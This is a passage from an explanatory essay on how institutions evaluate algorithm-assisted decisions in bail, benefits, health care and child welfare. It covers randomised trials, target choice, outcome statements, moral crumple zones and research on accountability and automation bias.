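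Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The scores may have separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and cash bail may have deterred hardly anyone. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave under one bail decision but not under the other.

If the second explanation is right, even a perfect tool would have barely changed the crime rate, because the decision it informed had little effect on crime. An institution that looks only at final outcomes might then abandon advice that improved its staff's predictions. If it looks only at predictive accuracy, it might keep paying for advice that makes no practical difference.

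Earlier research on the PSA shows why randomisation is worth the effort. The supplement to Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper describes before-and-after studies of places that adopted the tool alongside other reforms. In two of them, release without a cash deposit rose by 20 and 11 percentage points with no matching change in missed court dates or new crime. In a third, missed court dates fell from 30% to 24% and new crime from 20% to 15%. In a fourth, missed court dates rose in the longer term. Because several reforms started at once, the studies could not show which of these changes the tool had caused.

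### Why the two bail studies seem to conflict

Angelova's study and the Dane County trial seem to conflict partly because they make different comparisons. Angelova's study compares judges, all of whom could see the algorithm, with the algorithm alone, and seems to show that judges should defer to it. The main result from Dane County compares a judge who could see the tool with the same judge without it, and seems to show that judges should not defer. Both findings could be true of one court, because judges with an algorithm can do worse than the algorithm alone and no better than they would have done without it.

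The studies disagree about how the tool would perform by itself, partly because of their thresholds. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of the Dane County cases, while the judge without it imposed cash bail in about 25%. A stricter rule will usually produce more needless bail, even if it ranks defendants as accurately as the judge does. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by adjusting the algorithm's cut-off until it released as many people as each judge did. The same adjustment might have narrowed the gap in Dane County.

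The tools also differed. The mid-Atlantic city developed its algorithm with data on its own defendants and updated it several times. In Dane County, people with higher PSA scores for missing court were only slightly more likely to miss it.

The two studies even defined failure differently. Angelova and colleagues counted either a missed court date or a new arrest, while the main results from Dane County concern new crime alone. With so many differences, a benefits office could not use either study to decide whether its officials should follow its system, and would need results from its own cases.

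### Evidence from other settings

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI advice has so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing decisions. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a clearer, negative effect from an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The agency randomly gave its analysts lists of cases drawn up either by managers or by an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower among analysts with the algorithm's lists. Suggested completion dates, also assigned to cases at random, raised timely completion by about 4 points. The experiment measured speed, however, and an agency might accept slower work if it led to better enforcement.

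Agreement with an algorithm can also change for reasons unrelated to the merits of a case. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Someone who saw only the agreement rate might have thought the judges had come to trust the algorithm.

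Decisions also depend on the resources available. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, studied caseworkers in St. Louis who assign homeless households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. Overrides in favour of a type of housing rose when recent departures had freed places in it. They were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. An analyst who compared two caseworkers without knowing how many places each had available could attribute a difference in their decisions to one caseworker's caution when the cause was a full shelter.

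In some settings outcomes can be measured for everyone, but the decision may have changed them. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines parole officers in Georgia who could override an algorithm's recommended level of supervision. Among 8,352 cases near the cut-offs between levels, 62% of parolees were arrested within three years when the officer followed the recommendation, compared with 55% when the officer chose stricter supervision and 63% when the officer chose lighter. Using what it describes as random assignment of officers, the paper concludes that the stricter overrides reduced reoffending and that the lighter ones had no significant effect.

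This is more favourable to human judgement than Angelova's result, but it doesn't prove that the officers were good at spotting risk. Stricter supervision might reduce reoffending for anyone who receives it, so officers could have achieved the same result by choosing parolees at random. Evidence of good judgement would have to show that the parolees they chose benefited more than others would have.

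### What each method needs from the record

All of these methods need the linked record described earlier, and each needs some fields of its own:

| Method | Extra fields | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Whether the office picked the case at random; its chance of selection; the official's original decision | To separate audited claims from those that someone found suspicious, and to scale up from the sample |
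| Comparing officials | Who decided; date, shift and place; how the case reached that person; the full score | To compare people who received similar cases, and to move the algorithm's cut-off to match each person's rate |
| Randomised display | Which group the case was in; the chance of being in it; the recommendation, even if hidden; whether it actually appeared on screen | To compare the groups as chance created them, and to measure how often people would have agreed anyway |

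The record for claim 417 includes the score, the official and the time, but not the reason the claim went to official 22. If a manager gives the most suspicious claims to the most experienced staff, those staff will find more overpayments regardless of how good their decisions are. The office would need to log the allocation rule and every exception to it.

When the office randomises which recommendations are shown, it must keep each claim in its original group even if something goes wrong. Suppose an official asks a colleague for a hidden recommendation because a claim looks difficult. If the office moves that claim into the "shown" group, the group will have a larger share of difficult claims than random assignment gave it, and *N* will no longer cancel. The office should leave the claim where it was and record separately that the official saw the recommendation.

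Albright found in Kentucky that recommendations can affect decisions separately from the predictions behind them. An office that hides the words "Investigate: high risk" but leaves a percentage visible is therefore running a different experiment from one that hides both. The model version also matters. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which ran a randomised field experiment in selective US college admissions, points out that the prediction a person sees depends partly on arbitrary choices made in building the model. Two equally reasonable versions might give the same applicant different scores.

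Researchers can sometimes work around a missing field. In St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues had to infer the standard assignment rule from past decisions before they could count departures from it, so their override rates are less certain than they would be if the system had stored a recommendation for each household. Angelova and colleagues had copies of the reports that judges read, so they could examine what judges knew that the algorithm did not use. But researchers cannot add random selection afterwards, so the benefits office would have to decide on audits and hidden recommendations before its officials start work on the claims.

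## The view that an institution must first state the outcomes it intends

The benefits office could run a careful experiment and learn that its officials find more overpayments when they see the AI's advice, but this would not tell it whether it should be looking for overpayments. The office might aim to recover public money, to pay every claimant the right amount, or to avoid disturbing eligible households. The same 1,000 records can show success at one of these aims and failure at another.

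Supporters of this view want an institution to write down its aims before anyone builds a model or designs a record. Otherwise, they argue, the available data will determine its aims. For example, the office's model may predict overpayments only because past investigators recorded them, and perhaps nobody ever decided that overpayments matter more than underpayments.

### How a goal changes to fit the data

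Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, watched this happen at a company they call CarCorp. One of them spent six months working as a data scientist for its parent firm. CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan to buy a car. It hoped that machine learning would improve the "quality" of these leads, so that dealers would keep buying them. The goal then changed in four steps:

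1. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good, and settled on whether a dealer could finance that person's purchase.
2. Dealers had different approval rules, so the team planned to predict which dealer would finance which person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved.
3. Credit scores strongly affect approval, so the team tried to predict those instead. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges.
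4. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. The task became to predict who was above 500.

For people close to the cut-off, the models did little better than chance, and the company halted the project. One business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling different kinds of bad credit apart, and no longer described it in terms of the original goal.

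Each step was reasonable, but they affected borrowers differently. Matching people to dealers would have given most of them some chance of a loan, but it would also have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. A cut-off at 500 might have led dealers to consider people they would once have ignored, but it would have hidden everyone below it. Passi and Barocas did not see the staff debate these consequences. They studied one project closely, though they report similar dynamics in several others at the firm.

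*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows the distinction between constructs and proxies from social science. A *construct*, such as medical need or a teacher's ability, cannot be observed directly. A *proxy* is an observable quantity that stands in for it. Problems arise when people treat the two as the same. For example, *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) considers an employer who uses past salary as a proxy for an employee's quality, and so carries existing gender and racial pay gaps into the assessment.

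Even monthly income depends on how an institution measures it. Britain's Universal Credit system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account during a one-month period that began when the person claimed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch finding that someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so get too little benefit. If the invented office used the same rule, it might record an "overpayment" only because someone's wages arrived a day early.

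### A US health programme that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose whom to offer them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

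The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Sicker people generally cost more, but the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the software selected automatically. The researchers calculated that this share would have been 46.5% without the disparity.

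None of the records described so far would have revealed this problem by itself. The log could have shown the right model and score, and the doctors could have given sensible reasons. An analyst who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found the software about equally accurate for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they asked whether cost was the right outcome, and because they could link the scores to diagnoses and laboratory results.

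The manufacturer confirmed the finding on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted chronic illness. The change reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, though Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports 84%.

Two years later, some of the same researchers turned the lesson into a procedure. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) tell organisations to write down an algorithm's *ideal target*, meaning what it should predict, before working with any data, and then to compare it with the *actual target*, the variable the algorithm does predict. In their example, a hospital manager describes a product as a "risk engine" and is confused when asked which variable it predicts. The answer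 is in the developer's promotional materials. In their work with dozens of organisations, the researchers found that algorithms with the wrong target were far more common than algorithms that had the right target but predicted it poorly for some groups. Organisations that seek such help may not be typical, but no organisation should be reassured by an algorithm's accuracy if it predicts the wrong target.

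Software can help to choose between candidate targets, but somebody still has to think of them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used records of 1,024 patients to test which of three outcomes was least biased: total costs, avoidable costs or active chronic conditions. Even the number of chronic conditions is a proxy, because the sickest patients are not always the ones an extra nurse can help most.

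### Allegheny County's choice of what to predict

Another difficulty with Allegheny County's child welfare tool was that the county helped produce the events the tool predicted. The county wanted to identify children at risk of maltreatment, but maltreatment often happens unseen, so the tool predicted removal from home and repeat calls to the hotline, which were in the county's database. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that the models learned from the county's records of calls between April 2010 and July 2014.

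In these records, children were removed after an investigation, and the county decided which calls to investigate. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods have 1,000 children each, and 50 in each suffer the same serious harm. The agency investigates 40 of these cases in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second, and removes every child it finds to be harmed. A model trained on these removals will put the risk at 4% in the first neighbourhood and 2% in the second. If staff follow the scores, they will investigate even more families in the first, and the next set of records will seem to confirm the model.

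An accuracy test would miss the problem. Passi and Barocas point out, in discussing arrest records, that if the same distortion affects both a model's training data and its test data, nobody can tell when the model is wrong. A second call to the hotline is not much better evidence. It shows that somebody was worried enough to call, and a family that regularly meets nurses, teachers and officials has more people around it who might call.

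*Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* describes similar loops in other settings. Predicting that a jobseeker will stay unemployed can help to make it true. A prediction that a pneumonia patient is at low risk can instead help to make itself false, by misleading the staff who decide how urgently the patient needs care.

The county's choice was defensible on practical grounds, because removal is a serious event that the database recorded and no direct measure of harm existed. The county also meant the score to supplement calls that gave too little information, not to define the purpose of child welfare, and De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that workers had other factors to consider. But a tool that predicts removals is a poor way to judge an agency that hopes to make them unnecessary. Oregon later built a similar tool and withdrew it in 2022, after critics published evidence of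 racial bias in Allegheny's tool.

Child welfare agencies already write down better aims for individual families. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian agency whose caseworkers draw up a plan with each family, giving objectives, activities, the reasons for them and an agreed timetable. One objective, paraphrased, was for a child to grow up in a home where the parents handle conflict in a healthy way, and the activity was for one person to learn to control his anger.

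The researchers tested whether language models could track progress towards such goals in caseworkers' notes. The models could identify progress and departures from the plan, but they missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, and staff most wanted help with those. The main language model was Llama 3.1, and much stronger models are now available. The plans are useful whichever model is used, because a reader can compare the outcome with them.

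### Whether a better target is enough

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine eight tools, including the Allegheny and health-cost tools, that use machine learning to predict people's futures in order to make decisions about them. They list seven flaws, including a mismatch between what a tool predicts and the real aim, and find at least partial evidence of each flaw in all eight tools. They conclude that such tools are illegitimate by default and that whoever deploys one must justify it. They chose especially consequential tools with enough documentation to criticise, not a random sample, and much of the evidence is circumstantial.

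Their argument also counts against a simple version of this view, because a well-chosen target does not guarantee a good decision. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is leaving because her family is moving to another city, extra tutoring will not keep her. The institution needs to state what it hopes to change and then find out whether its action changes it. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) also warns against treating prediction as an isolated task and calls for a focus on interventions.

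### The parts of an outcome statement

The invented benefits office might write this outcome statement:

| Part | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Each claimant receives the amount the law provides, give or take £10 a month | Treating the number of investigations as an achievement |
| People counted | Everyone who claims, whether or not anyone investigates them | Judging the office only on the cases it chose to examine |
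| Time horizon | Payment errors within 3 months of the decision; rent arrears within 6 | Declaring success before the harm appears |
| Cost of each kind of error | An undetected overpayment is as bad as two needless investigations; an undetected underpayment is as bad as four | Leaving the choice to whoever sets the threshold |
| Limits | No official may stop payments before trying to contact the claimant | Buying a better average by mistreating a few people |
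| Who may change it | The office's board, in a new dated version that leaves the old one on file | Moving the goal after seeing the results |

The *result* should describe something that happens to people. "Investigate 180 claims" describes the office's own activity, and the office could do that while paying everybody the wrong amount.

An institution needs to define the *people counted* carefully because its records over-represent those it already deals with. Wang and colleagues note that Allegheny's data covered families who used public services, but not better-off families who paid for similar help through private insurance. The *time horizon* matters as much. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so an arrest in the third year does not count.

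The *cost of each kind of error* is the value judgement behind every risk threshold and the weight *w* in the bail experiment. The *limits* cover what the institution will not trade for anything else. Without them, a large enough gain in recovered money could seem to justify leaving a few families without food.

The last part guards against what happened at CarCorp, where the goal changed several times. Changing a goal is often sensible, since people learn what is possible as they work. If the office keeps dated versions of its goal, and perhaps gives copies to its auditor, a reader can judge each decision by the goal in force when it was made.

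### Three statements applied to the same 1,000 claims

The office's existing records give three different answers, depending on the result it wanted:

| Intended result | What the records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Recover money | 66 overpayments found | The amounts, and the cost of finding them |
| Pay everyone correctly | No verdict possible | Underpayments, which nobody looked for |
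| Spare eligible households | 114 households investigated without cause | What each investigation did to the household |

An office that wants to recover money would start with the 66 overpayments, but it also needs to know the amounts recovered to tell whether the investigations covered their cost. If each investigation costs £100, the 180 investigations cost £18,000, and the office must recover an average of about £273 per overpayment to cover that. The 30 claims that the official added to the system's list contained only 6 overpayments, so the office must recover an average of £500 from each of those to cover the £3,000 spent investigating them.

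An office that wants to pay everyone correctly can conclude almost nothing from these records, because its investigators looked only for overpayments. A result of "no overpayment" could describe a claimant who receives the right amount or one who receives too little. The other 820 claims could contain underpayments too. More records of the same kind would not help, and a model that learned from them would never flag a claimant as underpaid. The office would have to check a random sample of claims for both overpayments and underpayments. If it checked 100 and found 5 underpayments, its best estimate would be 50 among the 1,000 claims, although the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 110.

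An office that wants to spare eligible households from investigation without cause would look at the 114 investigations that found no overpayment. These were without cause only in hindsight, since official 22 had a good reason to look into claim 417. The official added 24 of the 114. The official also spared between 0 and 50 eligible households by dismissing 50 of the system's flags, and the office can't narrow that range because of selective labels. The total also counts every household equally, whether it lost an afternoon or, like the claimant in claim 417, 21 days of payments.

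The office has already made a choice between the first and third aims, though perhaps without noticing. Take the threshold rule from medicine, with *C* as the harm of a needless investigation and *B* as the benefit of finding an overpayment. When the head of compliance set the threshold at 30%, the implied value was:

*C* / (*C* + *B*) = 0.3, and therefore *B* ≈ 2.3 × *C*

So finding one overpayment was worth about 2.3 needless investigations. By that standard, the 150 flagged claims were worth investigating, with 1.5 needless investigations for each overpayment found, but the official's 30 additions were not, with 4. If the office valued finding an overpayment at 5 needless investigations, the additions would be worth investigating too. Thirty claims are too few to judge anyone by, but even with 3,000, the judgment would depend on how many needless investigations the office would accept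 to find one overpayment, which it never wrote down.

### When there is less to share out

The effects of an aim such as "help those in greatest need first" depend on the budget, even though the aim sounds complete. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways to share out a scarce service. *Hierarchical prioritisation* serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next. If the supply runs out partway through a category, everyone in that category has an equal chance of being served. *Weighted prioritisation* reserves a fixed share of the service for each category.

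Suppose a housing office has 100 applicants in high need and 100 in lower need. Group A has 80 members in high need and 20 in lower need, and group B has the reverse. The weighted scheme gives 60% of homes to high-need applicants and 40% to lower-need applicants.

| Homes available | Ranked: chance for A and B | Weighted: chance for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90% and 60% | 84% and 66% |
| 100 | 80% and 20% | 56% and 44% |
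| 50 | 40% and 10% | 28% and 22% |

Under ranking, members of group A are 1.5 times as likely as members of group B to get a home when there are 150 homes, and 4 times as likely when there are 50. Under weighting, the ratio stays at about 1.3. Moon and Guha show mathematically that under ranking the ratio can grow without limit as resources shrink. However, the gap between the two groups' chances under ranking is 30 percentage points in both cases, so an office that reported only the gap could claim that nothing had changed.

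Ranking may still be right, since group A has more people in high need. But officials who adopted it when homes were plentiful may not have intended its effects in a shortage. Moon and Guha also warn against assuming that an efficient algorithm lets an agency do "more with less". An outcome statement for a scarce service should therefore cover what happens if the budget falls.

### Several aims, and aims left vague on purpose

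Critics reply that public bodies rarely have a single aim. A benefits office has to pay people correctly and quickly, deter fraud, protect public money and treat claimants decently. Politicians may also leave a law vague because they could not have passed a precise one. Wang and colleagues describe welfare rules that start from a loose agreement to help people who are "deserving". Legislators who disagree about who deserves help can all vote for that wording. An office that must define "deserving" may reopen the dispute or settle it without a vote.

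Having several aims is the easier problem, because a statement can list several results without combining them into one score. The office could separately report overpayments found, underpayments found and households investigated without cause, and let a forum debate how to weigh them against each other.

Vagueness about intended outcomes is harder to defend once an institution uses a model. A caseworker can apply a loose standard by judging each case, but software needs a specific variable and a specific threshold. Somebody will choose these, either openly or hidden in the software's settings. Jacobs and Wallach accept that some concepts, such as fairness, will always have competing meanings. They ask only that people say which meaning they are measuring, and that they discuss disagreements about values as such rather than as mathematical disputes.

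This reply doesn't remove the political risk. A coalition that held together because a word was ambiguous may break up once the institution publishes a table of how serious it considers each kind of error. Some institutions will therefore keep their statements bland, and a forum can't test an institution's record against a promise of "fair and efficient decisions".

### Gaming the stated measure

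Once people know how they will be judged, they may improve the measure without improving what it stands for. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Jacobs and Wallach discuss US school districts that scored teachers by changes in their pupils' test results and used the scores to decide budgets and dismissals. Some schools manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test. The scores were also unstable. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

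People may also change their behavior in response to a system that judges them. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate donated kidneys partly by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed when they were young would have had a better chance of getting one, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason to take less care of their kidneys. The proposal failed partly for this reason.

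At the benefits office, an official who must find 66 overpayments could look for small, obvious ones and ignore complicated fraud. An official who must avoid needless investigations could stop investigating. The office can discourage both by tracking the two measures together, having someone else check random claims, and not basing pay or promotion on a single number. A manager could still redefine "overpayment", which would improve every figure at once, so the dated statement should also define the term.

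An institution can also game its own statement by promising something easy, so an auditor should review the aims themselves as well as whether the office met them. Leaving the aims unstated does not prevent gaming, because managers will still measure something, and outsiders will find it harder to notice when that measure no longer reflects the institution's purpose.

### Who has authority to settle the aims

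The legislature's purpose comes first, because the legislature creates the office's powers. If Parliament granted those powers so that claimants would receive the right amount, a manager who instead aimed to recover as much money as possible would fail the English courts' proper-purpose test. Sometimes the law largely determines which outcomes count. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges could by law consider only the risks of a missed court date and a new arrest.

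Where the law leaves room, people who answer to the public should decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error and what limits to set. They could be a minister, an elected council or a board appointed by either. Analysts can advise on what the office can measure and how long results take to appear. The provider should not decide by default. Wang and colleagues argue that government agencies often don't notice that they are delegating policy to the developer when they buy such a system. A private company is freer to choose its own aims, though Wang and colleagues would demand more justification the more seriously its decisions affect people.

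Claimants should have a say as well, because needless investigations harm them and they know things about that harm that the office does not. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* describes a health plan whose ethics programme brought together patients, care providers, employers and policymakers to write a framework for using and buying algorithms. Such a group can advise, but it can't override a statute, and its members may not represent everyone affected.

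Whoever settles the aims should do so before choosing the tool. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) urges US state officials to ask whether to use AI at all before they ask how. If the benefits office wants to pay people correctly, it might do better to fix the way employers report wages, which would have prevented the mistake in claim 417. If nobody settles the aims, each official has to decide alone how to weigh public money against claimants' hardship whenever a flag appears, and two officials with identical files may reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule.

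## The view that record-keeping shifts blame and distorts work

The other four views all assume that a better record leads to fairer judgements or better decisions. Sceptics think it can make both worse. Managers, journalists and courts can use the record to blame whoever signed the decision, even if that person had little control over what went wrong. Once staff know what the office records, they may also start working to make the record look good.

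### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it often absorbs the blame. This protects the technology's reputation for reliability, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact of a crash.

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so operators had to infer the level from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed "human error" in their headlines, referring to the operators' errors but not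 those of the designers or managers.

In another of Elish's cases, a recording helped direct blame toward the safety driver of a self-driving car. The car, an Uber test vehicle, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A camera inside it had filmed the driver glancing down just before the impact, and American television repeated the clip. The local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. The footage showed only the driver's part in the accident. Prosecutors never charged the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

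The benefits office's record would be similarly lopsided if the file on claim 417 named official 22 but not the manager who set the 30% threshold. Officials can also shift blame away from themselves by using an AI recommendation to excuse a decision.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and does not claim that every automated system creates a crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so its technicians could not have known of the error unless a patient complained of pain. Months of inquiries had traced the accidents to the manufacturer's software before the public heard about them. Official 22 is more exposed to blame than those technicians were, because she could read the file and had the power to refuse the investigation.

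Some operators do deserve blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* argues that it is plausibly negligent to follow a system's cue without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. Blame then depends largely on what was readily accessible, which varies with the time available. An official with half an hour could easily find a letter on page 40 of a file, but one with four minutes would struggle to.

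### Oversight that makes a weak tool acceptable

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and the policies make faulty or controversial tools look acceptable because a person appears to be in charge. This gives the public a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

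On this argument, better records could make matters worse because an office can show a parliamentary committee 200 signed decisions even if nobody could have spotted the errors in the scores. Staff may also have to defend the results. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes workers who must justify AI-generated decisions they did not make and often do not fully understand.

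The accounting scholar Michael Power made a broader argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), which calls audits "rituals of verification". Auditors can rarely check all of an organisation's work, so they check its system for controlling the work. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit, and a successful audit reassures the public whether or not the work is good. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals fits this description well, because its random checks did more to placate Congress than to correct decisions. However, researchers could expose that failure only because they had the Board's case data.

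Green's first claim is too strong for some settings. Allegheny County's hotline workers partly compensated for wrong scores, though they had other sources to check. An official who sees only a score and a summary has much less information for spotting a wrong score.

### Following one rule through five stages

In the 1990s Philip Agre, an American scholar of computing, pointed out that computers can track an activity only after somebody has reorganised it into steps they can register. Agre called this *capture*. Chappidi and colleagues call it *accountability capture* when the tracking is meant to hold people to account.

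Suppose the benefits office requires officials to read the whole file before deciding on a flagged claim, and wants proof that they do.

1. *Analysis.* Managers study how officials handle a flag and break the work into units. They can't observe reading, but the software can register when a file is open.
2. *Articulation.* They define the permitted sequence as opening the file, keeping it open for at least five minutes, and entering a decision. Telephoning an employer is not in the sequence.
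3. *Imposition.* The office writes the sequence into its staff procedures, and the software disables the decision button until the five minutes are up.
4. *Instrumentation.* The software starts logging the times, and officials adapt. Some read more carefully. Others open a file and answer their emails, and a few stop telephoning employers, because the calls slow them down and earn no credit.
5. *Elaboration.* Managers analyse the logs, tell the auditor that average reading time has doubled, and start to compare officials. When they learn about the emails, they add software that tracks mouse movements, and the cycle begins again.

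Every entry in this log is true, and a hash chain would confirm that nobody had altered it, but a record that an official opened a file doesn't prove that they read it. The rule may still have done some good, since officials who never used to open the file now have to. Chappidi and colleagues accept that accountability is often meant to change people's behaviour.

Similar cycles happen in real workplaces. Some employers that require office attendance count how often each person taps a card at the door. Staff responded with "coffee badging", tapping in and leaving soon afterwards. Amazon then redefined an office visit as a stay of at least two hours, which an employer can enforce only by also tracking when people leave.

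### What 100 practitioners reported

Chappidi and colleagues looked for signs of accountability capture in their survey of 100 practitioners, 87 of whom worked in organisations that kept automatic records. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the changes positive. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour, for example by taking more care over customers' details, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping.

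The survey also suggests that records kept for one purpose are used for another. In 47% of responses, organisations used their records to monitor or improve staff performance, while in 31% they kept them to comply with laws and regulations. One respondent wanted to be able to tell if employees "go rogue". Others described colleagues who became depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Only 18% considered reuse of the data a concern. Chappidi and colleagues warn that workers in low-paid or insecure jobs are especially at risk from such surveillance, and suggest policies to restrict it.

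These figures can't show how common the problems are. Chappidi and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and screened 400 people with experience of software development to find their 100 participants. Most had five years' experience or less, and few are likely to have been caseworkers or judges. They reported on their colleagues as well as themselves, and a manager might call closer checking a positive change when the people being checked would not. The answers also seem slightly inconsistent, because more people reported attempts at evasion than reported any change in employees' behaviour. Even with a random sample of 100, the true figure for evasion could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%.

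Staff may object less to tracking if no person is watching. In experiments by Raveendhran and Fast (2021), people expected to feel more motivated if technology, rather than a person, tracked them. But they were predicting how they would feel, and a linked record is meant for people to read.

### Experiments on being answerable

Sceptics emphasise evasion, but people sometimes think harder when they expect to answer for a decision. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse. It prompts the most self-critical thinking when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone who:

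- wants an accurate answer, but whose own views they don't know;
- cares about how they reach a decision more than about which decision they reach;
- is reasonably well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask.

Many workplaces fail these conditions. If official 22's manager obviously wants more investigations, the official knows which answer the manager would prefer. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising staff, found that accountability could lead them to favour information that was "socially acceptable" to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

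Experiments with automated aids have given mixed results. Skitka's *Automation* describes a simulated flight task in which 80 students worked with or without a computer that warned them of events. The computer failed to mention six events. Students who had the computer missed 2.44 of these on average, while those without it missed 0.18. The computer also gave six wrong instructions that other instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, although they knew that the computer could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

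Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors from automation bias when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who had to identify enemies in a simulation. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but accountability removed the difference.

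Professional pilots did not respond in the same way. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested them with airline-style cockpit automation and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. Yet when the researchers looked at the data again, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This may mean that accountability helps when pilots feel it themselves, or only that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

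In a more recent experiment, *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants using a recruitment dashboard with AI recommendations. Some participants read that they were responsible for the decision, some read that the system could make errors, and the rest received only general information. Those who read about errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but those who read about their responsibility did not. A reminder is a weak form of accountability because nobody asks for an explanation afterwards, but many institutions do little more than remind staff that the final decision is theirs.

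None of these experiments used a current AI system. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) had 40 people work alongside an AI agent and found that those who expected to justify their strategy shared more resources, which is a different behavior from catching an agent's mistakes. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026) registers an experiment, due to run until December 2027, on whether accountability for an AI tool's errors changes how much people rely on its forecasts.

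### Answering for the process or for the result

An institution can hold officials accountable for how they reached a decision (*process accountability*) or for how it turned out (*outcome accountability*). Lerner and Tetlock's review favours process accountability, but much of the research behind that advice consists of single laboratory sessions, in which people had no time to learn from their results.

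*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a much longer test, in which 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament were randomly assigned to answer for their process, their accuracy or both equally. Everyone received the same training and could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

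Half of each process score came from other forecasters, who rated how useful a person's written reasoning was. The other half came from behaviour that software could count, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included. Forecasters did not know exactly which behaviours the software counted, which made the score harder to game.

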